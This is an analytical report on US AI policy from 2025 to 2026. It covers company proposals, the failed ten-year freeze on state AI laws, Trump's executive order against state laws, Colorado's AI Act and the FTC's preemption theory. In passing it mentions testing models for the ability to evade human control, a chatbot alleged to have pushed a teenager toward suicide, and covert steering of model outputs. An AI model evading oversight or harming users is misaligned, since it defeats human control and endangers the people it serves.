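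OpenAI supported public funding for infrastructure through tax credits, loans, a sovereign wealth fund and government commitments to buy computing power. It also proposed a National Transmission Highway Act to build power lines, fiber and gas pipelines. Its proposed "AI Economic Zones" would have faster permits, perhaps including a national security waiver from environmental review. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it give some orders priority over others, to get gas turbines and transformers to data centers sooner. OpenAI also suggested requiring AI companies to provide computing power to public universities.

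OpenAI also wanted to sell to the government. It complained that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, and asked for a faster path and temporary waivers. Its submission called for light-touch regulation, with few duties for developers, alongside substantial public investment and purchasing. In November 2025, OpenAI also called for public spending on resilience.

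### Google's request without a trade

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also asked the administration to support overriding state laws "that affect frontier AI models", but did not make this request depend on testing. It asked for a national approach to privacy as well. Separately, it wanted the Commerce Department to develop voluntary evaluations for dangers where the government has special knowledge, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Other countries would then accept a developer's test results from its home government, which Google called "test once, run everywhere". This would spare American companies repeated tests abroad, but it would make every country depend on the quality of the first test.

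Google preferred that existing regulators, rather than a new AI law, govern uses of AI. A mistake by a system in an emergency room matters more than one by autocorrect, and an agency that already oversees hospitals is better placed to judge it. Google wanted regulators to intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". It favored disclosure through model cards, the short technical summaries that developers already publish, and opposed disclosure mandates that would expose trade secrets or show attackers how to get around a model's protections.

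Google also proposed that when AI causes harm, whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for that step. If an employer uses a general-purpose model to screen job applicants, the developer may never see how the employer set up the system, so it makes sense to hold the employer responsible. But Google also argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". This does not follow from its rule, because the developer usually has the most control over what a model will refuse to do.

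### Regulate use, not development

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) stated the principle behind these proposals most directly in its submission to the Action Plan, which urged the government to regulate harms and leave model development alone. The firm developed the principle most fully in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in December 2025, which sets out nine pillars for a federal law. By then, a16z was also funding a super PAC. According to The Daily Upside, the roadmap appeared while nearly 300 state lawmakers were opposing efforts to curtail state AI laws and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was planning consumer protections.

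In the roadmap, a16z proposes applying fraud law to people who commit fraud with AI and civil rights law to companies whose AI tools discriminate in hiring. The Justice Department and other enforcement agencies would look for gaps in existing laws. Any new law would address only "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. Congress would take the lead on regulating model development, and states could still prosecute harmful uses and hear lawsuits over injuries. The firm also wants extra protections for children, including parental controls and protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts.

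In StationLM's transcript of the firm's podcast, a speaker defends the principle by arguing that nobody has a stable definition of AI, so a law that tries to describe the technology will be full of loopholes. In this view, governments should also wait until risks are known, because only then can they identify the conduct to forbid. According to a16z's episode notes, uncertainty about regulation also discourages open-source releases, helps large companies that can afford lawyers, and pushes researchers toward Chinese models.

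Defining AI is a problem for laws on its use as well, since a law on AI in hiring must define which software counts as AI. The frontier laws avoid some of this difficulty by using a compute threshold. Concern for startups is a better argument against broad disclosure duties than against SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. The burden on open-source developers is a stronger objection, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back or supervise what others do with them. A duty to prevent misuse might therefore stop it from publishing them.

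The roadmap does include one national rule for developers. They would publish "AI model facts", similar to a nutrition label, listing who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the types of input and output it supports, its languages, and its license or terms of service. Less powerful models would be exempt. None of these facts concerns safety testing, dangerous capabilities or incidents. Anthropic had proposed in July 2025 that the largest developers disclose their safety practices. If Congress adopted a16z's list as a ceiling on state requirements, the label would replace SB 53's safety frameworks and incident reports, and a developer could fill it out accurately and completely even if its model were dangerous.

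### A hard case: weapons help for an anonymous user

Suppose someone opens an account under a false name and gets a model to help make a dangerous pathogen. A rule on use makes this illegal, but the police must still find the user, and if the first sign of the crime is an outbreak, punishment comes too late for the victims. Such a rule works better against an employer or a lender, which is easy to find and has money to lose in a lawsuit.

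The developer of a misused model is easier to find than the person who misused it, and could have prevented the harm by training the model to refuse, screening requests or withholding the model. SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess the risk before release and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. The a16z roadmap contains neither duty. It would leave injury claims to the states, so victims could still sue, but a16z wants judges to consider whether a defendant followed good practice for a company of its size. Google's position on misuse, taken literally, would also rule out those lawsuits.

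The firm's third pillar makes an exception to its principle by suggesting that a federal technical office test AI models for weapons-related capabilities and the ability to evade human control, whether or not anyone has misused them. However, the roadmap neither requires developers to submit their models nor explains what would happen if a model failed. The firm also argues that AI adds no new net risk in cybersecurity because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. Equal improvements do not necessarily cancel out, since an attacker needs only one weakness and a defender has to find and repair them all.

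A defender of the principle could reply that a user with instructions still needs materials, which the government can control without knowing who asked the model. In July 2025, the White House recommended requiring institutions that receive federal research funding to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). This rule on use could stop a user who lied to the chatbot, but not one who buys outside those institutions. Cyberattacks have no equivalent supplier, so the last practical chance to prevent misuse is often at the model or the service through which people reach it.

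A defender of regulating use could also argue that a model adds little if a textbook offers the same help. That may be true of one model but not its successor, and only testing can show whether it is. Regulating use therefore works best for harms by identifiable companies. For weapons, it also needs at least compulsory testing of models and some consequence for those that fail, which are both rules on development.

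### Regulatory sandboxes

The companies also wanted faster decisions. OpenAI asked for a "sandbox for American start-ups". A regulatory sandbox suspends certain rules while a company tests a product under agreed conditions. Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, and more than fifty countries have used them for financial services, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

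Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs that committee, introduced a federal version on September 10, 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company would apply to the director of the White House science office, list the federal rules it wanted waived, and explain why the benefits outweighed the risks. The director would have 14 days to send the application to the agency responsible for each rule. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the director would presume that it did not object. A company could appeal a refusal to the director, who could overrule the agency. The waiver would take effect once the company signed an agreement on how it would limit the risks.

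Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. The director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the problem. A company would have to report consumer harm within 72 hours. If it broke the agreement, it would get at least 30 days to fix the problem before the director could revoke the waiver. The program would end 12 years after it began.

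Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to the automatic approvals and to the director's power to overrule agencies, Biometric Update reported. Cruz replied that a sandbox "is not a free pass". The bill preserves consumers' existing rights to sue, and companies would remain subject to rules they had not asked to have waived. But an agency could not fine a company for breaking a waived rule while the company kept to its agreement. The director, a White House official, could also submit an application and, if the agency refused it, approve it on appeal. Other companies could apply to use the same waiver.

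The waivers could also lead to permanent repeal. Each year, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or abolish, and the bill would speed up votes on resolutions based on that list. State laws would remain in force, because the waivers cover only federal rules. The American Institute of Physics's tracker page *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

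### Permits and funding conditions in the AI Action Plan

The administration published its Action Plan on July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate struck the proposed freeze on state AI laws. OpenAI had proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for preemption. The plan included the voluntary partnership, with CAISI evaluating frontier models for national security risks alongside developers, and endorsed regulatory sandboxes at agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Preemption still required an act of Congress.

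The companies got much of what they had asked for on construction. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. AGORA's text of the plan calls for new exclusions that would spare many data center projects a full study. The plan would also extend an existing program that speeds up federal infrastructure permits to all eligible data centers and their power projects, open federal land for construction, and explore a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that builders could use without first notifying the government. Local zoning and state utility rules would still apply.

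The plan also used federal money to pressure states. The White House budget office was to work with agencies that have discretionary AI funding so that they would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funds if its rules might make the spending less effective. Tech Policy Press called this "a soft moratorium on state AI laws". Unlike under preemption, a state could keep enforcing its law if it accepted the loss of money. The approach also gives federal officials more discretion, because the plan opposed "burdensome" state rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", without defining either. A state therefore could not know in advance whether a law like SB 53 would cost it a grant.

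The budget office's instruction applied only where "consistent with applicable law", and agencies generally cannot add grant conditions that Congress has not authorized. The plan also told the Federal Communications Commission to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. That statute governs communications by wire and radio, so it is an uncertain basis for challenging a state law on how companies train or test AI models.

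## The ten-year freeze on state AI laws

Before the Action Plan set its funding conditions, Republicans in Congress tried between May and July 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, first with an outright ban and then with a condition on federal broadband money. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

### The "learning period"

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 he argued that the country needed a halt to new AI rules more than the pause in AI development that some critics wanted. His proposed "learning period" would have blocked new federal AI regulators and licensing schemes as well as state laws, though he expected states to keep their traditional authority over education, insurance and law enforcement. If a national framework proved impossible, he wanted states to agree among themselves on matching light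 rules.

In early 2025, a House working group on privacy asked for comments on state AI laws. Thierer (2025) replied in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Congress should ideally override them outright. But he doubted that lawmakers could agree on what a federal framework should contain, so he proposed a time-limited freeze instead. He argued that it would give small companies and open-source developers room to grow while officials learned which problems needed new rules. At a minimum, he wanted to stop state laws on frontier models, such as the vetoed SB 1047. He also wanted to stop new laws on AI discrimination, because states defined terms such as "high-risk" and "developer" inconsistently. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed the best-known of those laws while calling on Congress to preempt such laws because of the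 varied burdens they create.

Thierer cited two precedents, both narrower than a freeze on AI rules. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, and the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 restrained federal regulators rather than states. The tax ban was temporary at first, but Congress made it permanent in 2016.

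### The House text and its exceptions

Senator Ted Cruz raised the idea of a freeze on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025, where Sam Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules. House Republicans put a freeze into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (*HR 1*). One section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI and barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

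Thierer had proposed a halt to new rules, but the House text also covered laws already in force. It placed no limit on federal regulators and left out his exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement. States could still have passed AI laws, but could not have enforced them until the ten years were over. The definition of an automated decision system covered any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. That could include insurance pricing software not normally called AI.

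The House allowed two exceptions. The first was for laws that make AI easier to use. A law qualified only if its primary purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or streamline procedures for adopting it. It also could not impose substantive requirements on AI, other than those in federal law or in general laws that treat comparable software the same way, and any fees had to be reasonable. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. On a literal reading, an ordinary consumer protection law would fail the first condition, because its purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. A state would then have had to argue that the law did not "regulate" AI at all.

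The second exception covered any provision with a criminal penalty. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the House added it shortly before the vote. It would have protected criminal bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but not civil rules on hiring or insurance. It would also have given states a reason to attach criminal penalties to new AI rules, so that they could be enforced.

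The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The bill also covered taxes, spending and Medicaid, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the freeze itself.

### Broadband money and the Byrd rule

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to another policy goal. The Senate parliamentarian advises on which provisions qualify. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that a ban on enforcing state laws was unlikely to qualify on its own.

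Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on spending. The Senate Commerce Committee's text, released on June 5, added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet access. States that wanted the new money would have to suspend their AI rules. Axios (2025) reported that a later version introduced the "temporary pause" label.

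The dispute then centered on how much money was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the condition would reach the whole program. Her memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, explained that the federal government had already promised the states money that they had not yet committed to the companies that would build the networks. The new text blocked spending under the entire BEAD statute unless a state complied, and it let officials withdraw earlier awards and reissue them with the AI condition attached. Utah, which requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, could have lost access to $317 million.

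Cruz's committee answered that the freeze was voluntary and that states that declined the new money would owe nothing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. Senate Democrats said the parliamentarian accepted the provision on condition that it apply only to the new $500 million, according to a release quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

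If the ruling held, the freeze would have been weak, because the new money averaged less than $10 million per state and California could have declined its share to keep its AI laws. If Cantwell was right, few states could have afforded to refuse, but the freeze would have invited a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funds to make them join a new program. Supporters wanted the measure to end the patchwork of state laws, which a truly voluntary program could not have done.

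### Supporters and opponents

The largest companies and the main business associations wanted the freeze. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described it as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and reported that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, compiled by Cruz's staff, includes endorsements from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the Consumer Technology Association. Conservative groups that campaign for lower taxes and less regulation, such as the Club for Growth and Americans for Prosperity, also backed the freeze. These supporters argued that conflicting state laws would hurt startups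 most.

Opposition to the freeze crossed party lines. Cantwell's list of opponents, published in the committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, the AFL-CIO, the Teamsters, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the National Association of Evangelicals and Steve Bannon. It also included insurance commissioners and securities regulators, because the definition of automated decisions extended into their fields.

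Republican governors were the most awkward opponents for Cruz. A majority of them, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, signed a letter against the freeze (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Roll Call reported that opposition in the Senate, including from Josh Hawley of Missouri, began forming as soon as the first Senate text appeared. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defectors could remove the provision if every Democrat joined them.

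Anthropic was the only AI developer on Cantwell's list. In a *New York Times* op-ed in June, Amodei wrote that he understood the motives for the freeze but considered it "far too blunt an instrument". He thought ten years was too long because AI could fundamentally change the world within two, and "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. He argued that without a federal plan, a freeze would give the country "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy behind them, according to The Verge's *Anthropic's CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*. His op-ed therefore left room for preemption that came with federal rules.

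### State rules removed, no federal rule added

Most opponents shared Amodei's last objection. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said the ban would have kept states from protecting their residents while "offering nothing in return at the federal level". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, wrote to lawmakers that companies would be free to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". She has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

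One reply from supporters was that plenty of law would remain. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, wrote that states could still pass technology-neutral rules. Fraud, civil rights and product liability law would still apply to AI. This is a reasonable answer for harms that older laws cover, provided the exceptions to the freeze are drafted properly. The exceptions in the House text were not. It is a poor answer for frontier models, because no general law requires a developer to publish its safety tests or report that a model has escaped its control. A freeze would have left both to the companies.

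The second reply came from Will Rinehart of AEI, a conservative think tank, who argued that lawmakers could avoid hard decisions by pointing to the states' activity. If Congress removed that "escape hatch", he said, it would face much more pressure to write a federal law. The argument leaves out the companies' interests. Once the freeze had relieved them of state rules, they would have had less reason to support a federal one, and a bill with real duties would have lost some of its most influential potential backers. The later record, though short, also favors the freeze's opponents. Serious federal bills with duties for frontier developers appeared after California and New York had passed their laws, when companies had something to gain from a national rule.

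Supporters also measured the patchwork by counting bills, as OpenAI had. Thierer cited more than 900 AI bills introduced in the first three months of 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 introduced in the whole year but only 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

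### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had planned an amendment to remove the freeze. Her state's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed, restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. On June 29, she dropped her amendment in return for a five-year freeze that would exempt laws protecting children and creators, Axios reported.

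The text of the compromise, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, exempted "generally applicable" laws, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, but only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Within hours, *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, argued that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would probably fail this test. The ELVIS Act deals almost entirely with AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court might have applied the burden test only to the last item in the list, judge-made common law, but a comma before the phrase suggested that it covered every item. Companies could probably have sued to settle the question, which would have left states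 defending their laws in court for years.

R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the wording as simply adding named examples to an existing exemption, but the wording also added a new burden test. A coalition of more than 130 organizations opposed to the compromise wrote that states would have to prove their laws were not too burdensome, although the text assigned the burden of proof to neither side. A weakness of the compromise was that it lacked the House version's general exception for criminal penalties, so a state criminal law aimed specifically at AI would have had to pass the burden test too.

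The funding clause was also still loosely worded. It now applied only to states that accepted some of the new $500 million. But if such a state then enforced a forbidden law, officials could take back "grant funds awarded" to it. The clause did not limit this to the new money, so a state that accepted a few million dollars could have put its original broadband grant at risk.

### The 99-1 vote

The deal ended in less than a day, when Blackburn joined Cantwell on Monday night in a new amendment to delete the whole provision. She said the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, according to Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. On the Senate floor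 she listed bills that Congress had failed to pass, including one against unauthorized digital copies of performers, and said the states had acted instead, the IAPP reported.

The Senate voted to remove the provision after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during an overnight session on dozens of amendments. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted to keep the provision. Cruz himself voted to remove it and blamed "outside interests". He said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and that it would have passed easily if Blackburn had not withdrawn from it.

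The vote shows that the freeze had no majority without Blackburn's support, but not that 99 senators opposed preemption. Cruz admitted that many colleagues would have preferred not to vote on the freeze, and Steyer, who opposed it, thought it might have survived a vote held only hours earlier. Once the deal collapsed, Republicans who had been willing to accept the freeze gained nothing by defending a provision certain to lose. The Senate passed the budget bill the same day, 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. The House approved the Senate's version on July 3, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

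### The defense bill

Supporters tried again that autumn through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill. Congress passes one every year, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, so preemption would not have needed a connection to spending. But without reconciliation, Republicans would have needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

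In November 2025, House majority leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were considering preemption, and Trump urged Congress to adopt a single federal standard, either in the defense bill or in a separate one. The CCIA estimated that month that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that its economist expected from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. State officials from both parties objected again. In early December, Scalise said that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure, and Congress passed the bill without preempting state AI laws. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which used broadband funds to pressure states without a vote in Congress.

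### What later drafters changed

Blackburn, who had ended the freeze, wanted Congress to legislate on children's safety and privacy before it blocked state laws, but she did not object to federal preemption in principle. FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* reports that by March 2026 she had introduced her own draft AI framework, which would have written Trump's December order into law. Her draft included preemption as part of a wider package.

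In the framework it released later that month, the White House also asked Congress to preempt state laws and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. These protections closely match the "kids, creators, and conservatives" of Blackburn's objection. This suggests that the drafters had learned what a Republican majority required, but the administration presented the package as a way to build public trust and win the AI race, not as a response to the vote. Its argument about a patchwork of conflicting state laws was unchanged.

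House drafters moved further from the 2025 model. One 2026 draft still included a freeze but shortened it to three years. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covered only developers training models above 10^26 operations. It limited preemption to new state duties on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. This narrower scope addresses the complaint that the 2025 freeze reached nearly every law on AI, but the drafters also had specific duties to work from in the frontier laws that states had passed in the meantime. On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal rule.

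## The executive order against state AI laws

By December 2025 Congress had twice declined to override state AI laws, so President Trump tried to weaken them with the powers he already had. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, tells federal officials to sue states, list objectionable laws, withhold broadband money and look for federal rules that might displace state ones. It also asks two advisers to draft legislation. The order itself cancels no state laws, which stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) pointed out a week after he signed it.

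Trump justified the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by repeating the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws and arguing that some states were regulating business beyond their borders. He also claimed that a Colorado law against discrimination might force AI models to "produce false results". Agencies missed most of the deadlines the order set.

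| Who | Task | Deadline | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by late June |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband funds to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | No notice by late June |
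| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not begun by March, for lack of a list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; not final by late November |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law | None | Framework released March 20 |

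In a June paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, Jung (2026) found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the order, the March framework and the FTC proposal as the main federal attempts to override state laws. It didn't mention a Commerce Department list, which suggests that Commerce still hadn't produced one.

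### The task force and the missing list

The Attorney General can already ask a federal court to block a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, so the Justice Department needed no new power to carry out its part of the order. The department's AI Litigation Task Force draws lawyers from the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Under the order, the task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy.

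That phrase helps the department choose which state laws to challenge, but it gives a judge no reason to rule against a state, because a president's policy preference does not displace state law. To win, the department has to show that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with an existing federal rule or is unlawful for some other reason.

The order required the Commerce Department to list the state laws to target. It cites a statute on the department's telecommunications duties, which allows officials to study and advise on policy but not to strike down state laws. The list must include any law that requires AI models to alter "truthful outputs", or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category could cover the laws in California, New York and Illinois that require safety reports.

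The missing list held up other parts of the order. States lose broadband money only if their laws are on the list, and the FCC's 90 days start when Commerce publishes it. According to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), the wait for Commerce also partly explained why the task force had filed no lawsuits by March. The Justice Department later went to court over Colorado's law, which Trump had named in the order.

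### Broadband money and the FCC

The 2025 Senate fight was over $500 million in new broadband money and whether the condition would reach beyond that money. Trump's order covers far more money, the "non-deployment funds" left in the BEAD broadband program after states pay to build their networks. Mondaq's March article estimated these funds at about $21 billion, roughly half the program.

Congress created BEAD and decided what states must do to receive its money. The order relies on the program's statute and denies funds to states with listed laws only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which leaves open whether the law allows any denial. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call (*State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*, 2026) that the government has limited power to change grant conditions unilaterally. The Senate's 99-1 vote against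 an AI condition on the same program makes it harder to argue that Congress had already authorized one.

Trump also told agencies to examine their other discretionary grants and determine whether they could require states either to pass no conflicting AI law or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce an existing one while receiving the money. This goes further than the AI Action Plan, which only told agencies to consider a state's regulatory climate.

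The order directed the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. An agency rule can override state law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject, a condition the Supreme Court set out in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). Congress has never clearly given the FCC power over AI models. By June, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had opposed FCC efforts to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

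### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act had not taken effect when Trump signed the order. It applied to any "high-risk" AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether to hire, insure or lend to them. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, compares the act with the law that replaced it.

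The act required developers and deployers (companies that use a system) to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". A bank that scored loan applicants with AI would have needed a written risk management policy and an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, known limitations and foreseeable risks of discrimination. It would have had to notify applicants before using the system and explain the decision afterward. Developers would have had to give the bank documentation of known discrimination risks. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act.

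Trump objected to the effect of these duties on a model's answers. Suppose the bank's model accurately predicted repayment but approved members of one group less often. The bank might worry about liability for the unequal results, and the developer might then change the predictions to even out approvals. But the act did not require that change. It required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, which they could have done by removing bad data or having a person review refusals.

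Attempts to amend Colorado's act had failed before the order, in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August. In the special session, legislators postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Governor Jared Polis then brought together companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in April 2026. The case led to a stay of enforcement only because the legislature was likely to replace the act, and no judge ruled on the act's constitutionality. On May 14 Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

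The new law drops the requirements for risk management policies and impact assessments, and the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Existing civil rights law applies instead. Developers must still describe a system's intended uses, the categories of its training data and its limitations. Deployers must give notice before using an automated system for a covered decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must let them see and correct their personal data and have a human reconsider.

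The replacement law covers a wider range of technology. It applies to technology that uses personal data and computation to materially influence a decision, which can include an ordinary scoring tool that nobody would call AI. But it no longer covers decisions about legal services, and it exempts many routine uses. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation, though the attorney general can deny this period for knowing or repeated violations. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation.

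The order and the lawsuit added pressure, but they were not the only cause of the rewrite, since negotiations began before either. They also set no precedent that the administration could use against another state.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Trump told the commission to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement in response on July 1, nearly four months after the deadline, following a 2-0 vote.

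The commission argues that AI companies present their systems as tools that try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal deceives its customers. If a state law pushes companies into such steering, the commission says, the law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The commission is claiming conflict preemption, since it acknowledges that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law.

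The proposal targeted Colorado's original act, which the state had already replaced. The commission argued that the new version raised many of the same concerns because its liability provisions put "pressure" on developers to alter outputs. The proposed statement did not treat ordinary AI errors as deception, since they come from technical limits rather than a hidden goal.

The FTC's remedy undercuts its preemption claim. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company can avoid deception by disclosing, repeatedly and conspicuously, that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users would otherwise expect. A developer could therefore adjust a hiring tool to comply with Colorado law and satisfy the FTC by disclosing the change to its customers. If a company can obey both laws, the FTC has to show instead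 that Colorado's law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve when it passed the FTC Act in 1914.

Moriarty (2026) writes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the commission barely makes that argument, and that its legal analysis concerns what companies claim about their models, not the political content of the models' answers. The theory could even expand regulation. If buyers also expect a chatbot to keep their data secure, or to recommend products without favoring advertisers, a company that fails to meet those expectations without warning them might be guilty of deception too.

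The premise that correcting for bias makes a model less accurate is only sometimes true. Equalizing results between groups can make predictions worse if the groups really differ on what the model measures, but bias can also be an error in the model. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with colleagues from 19 other states and the District of Columbia, pointed to a company that paid $365,000 to settle with the federal employment commission after its AI tool automatically rejected job applicants above a certain age. The attorneys general added that developers already alter outputs for good reasons, for example to refuse help with weapons.

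IAPP's *A view from DC* gives an example of a firmer claim to override state law. In the 1980s the FTC banned certain aggressive debt collection tactics that some states expressly allowed. Creditors sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban because the commission had written it to override state law only where the two directly conflicted. That ban was a binding rule, which takes about seven years to make, whereas a policy statement is nonbinding guidance. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also objected on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the proposal would make the commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

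### The dormant commerce clause

The administration's other main argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, so it doesn't depend on a federal AI law. Under this doctrine, which courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, states may not unduly obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not acted. Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

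State AI laws generally treat local and outside companies alike. California's SB 53 falls heavily on California's own industry, so it would be hard to argue that the state is protecting its companies from competitors.

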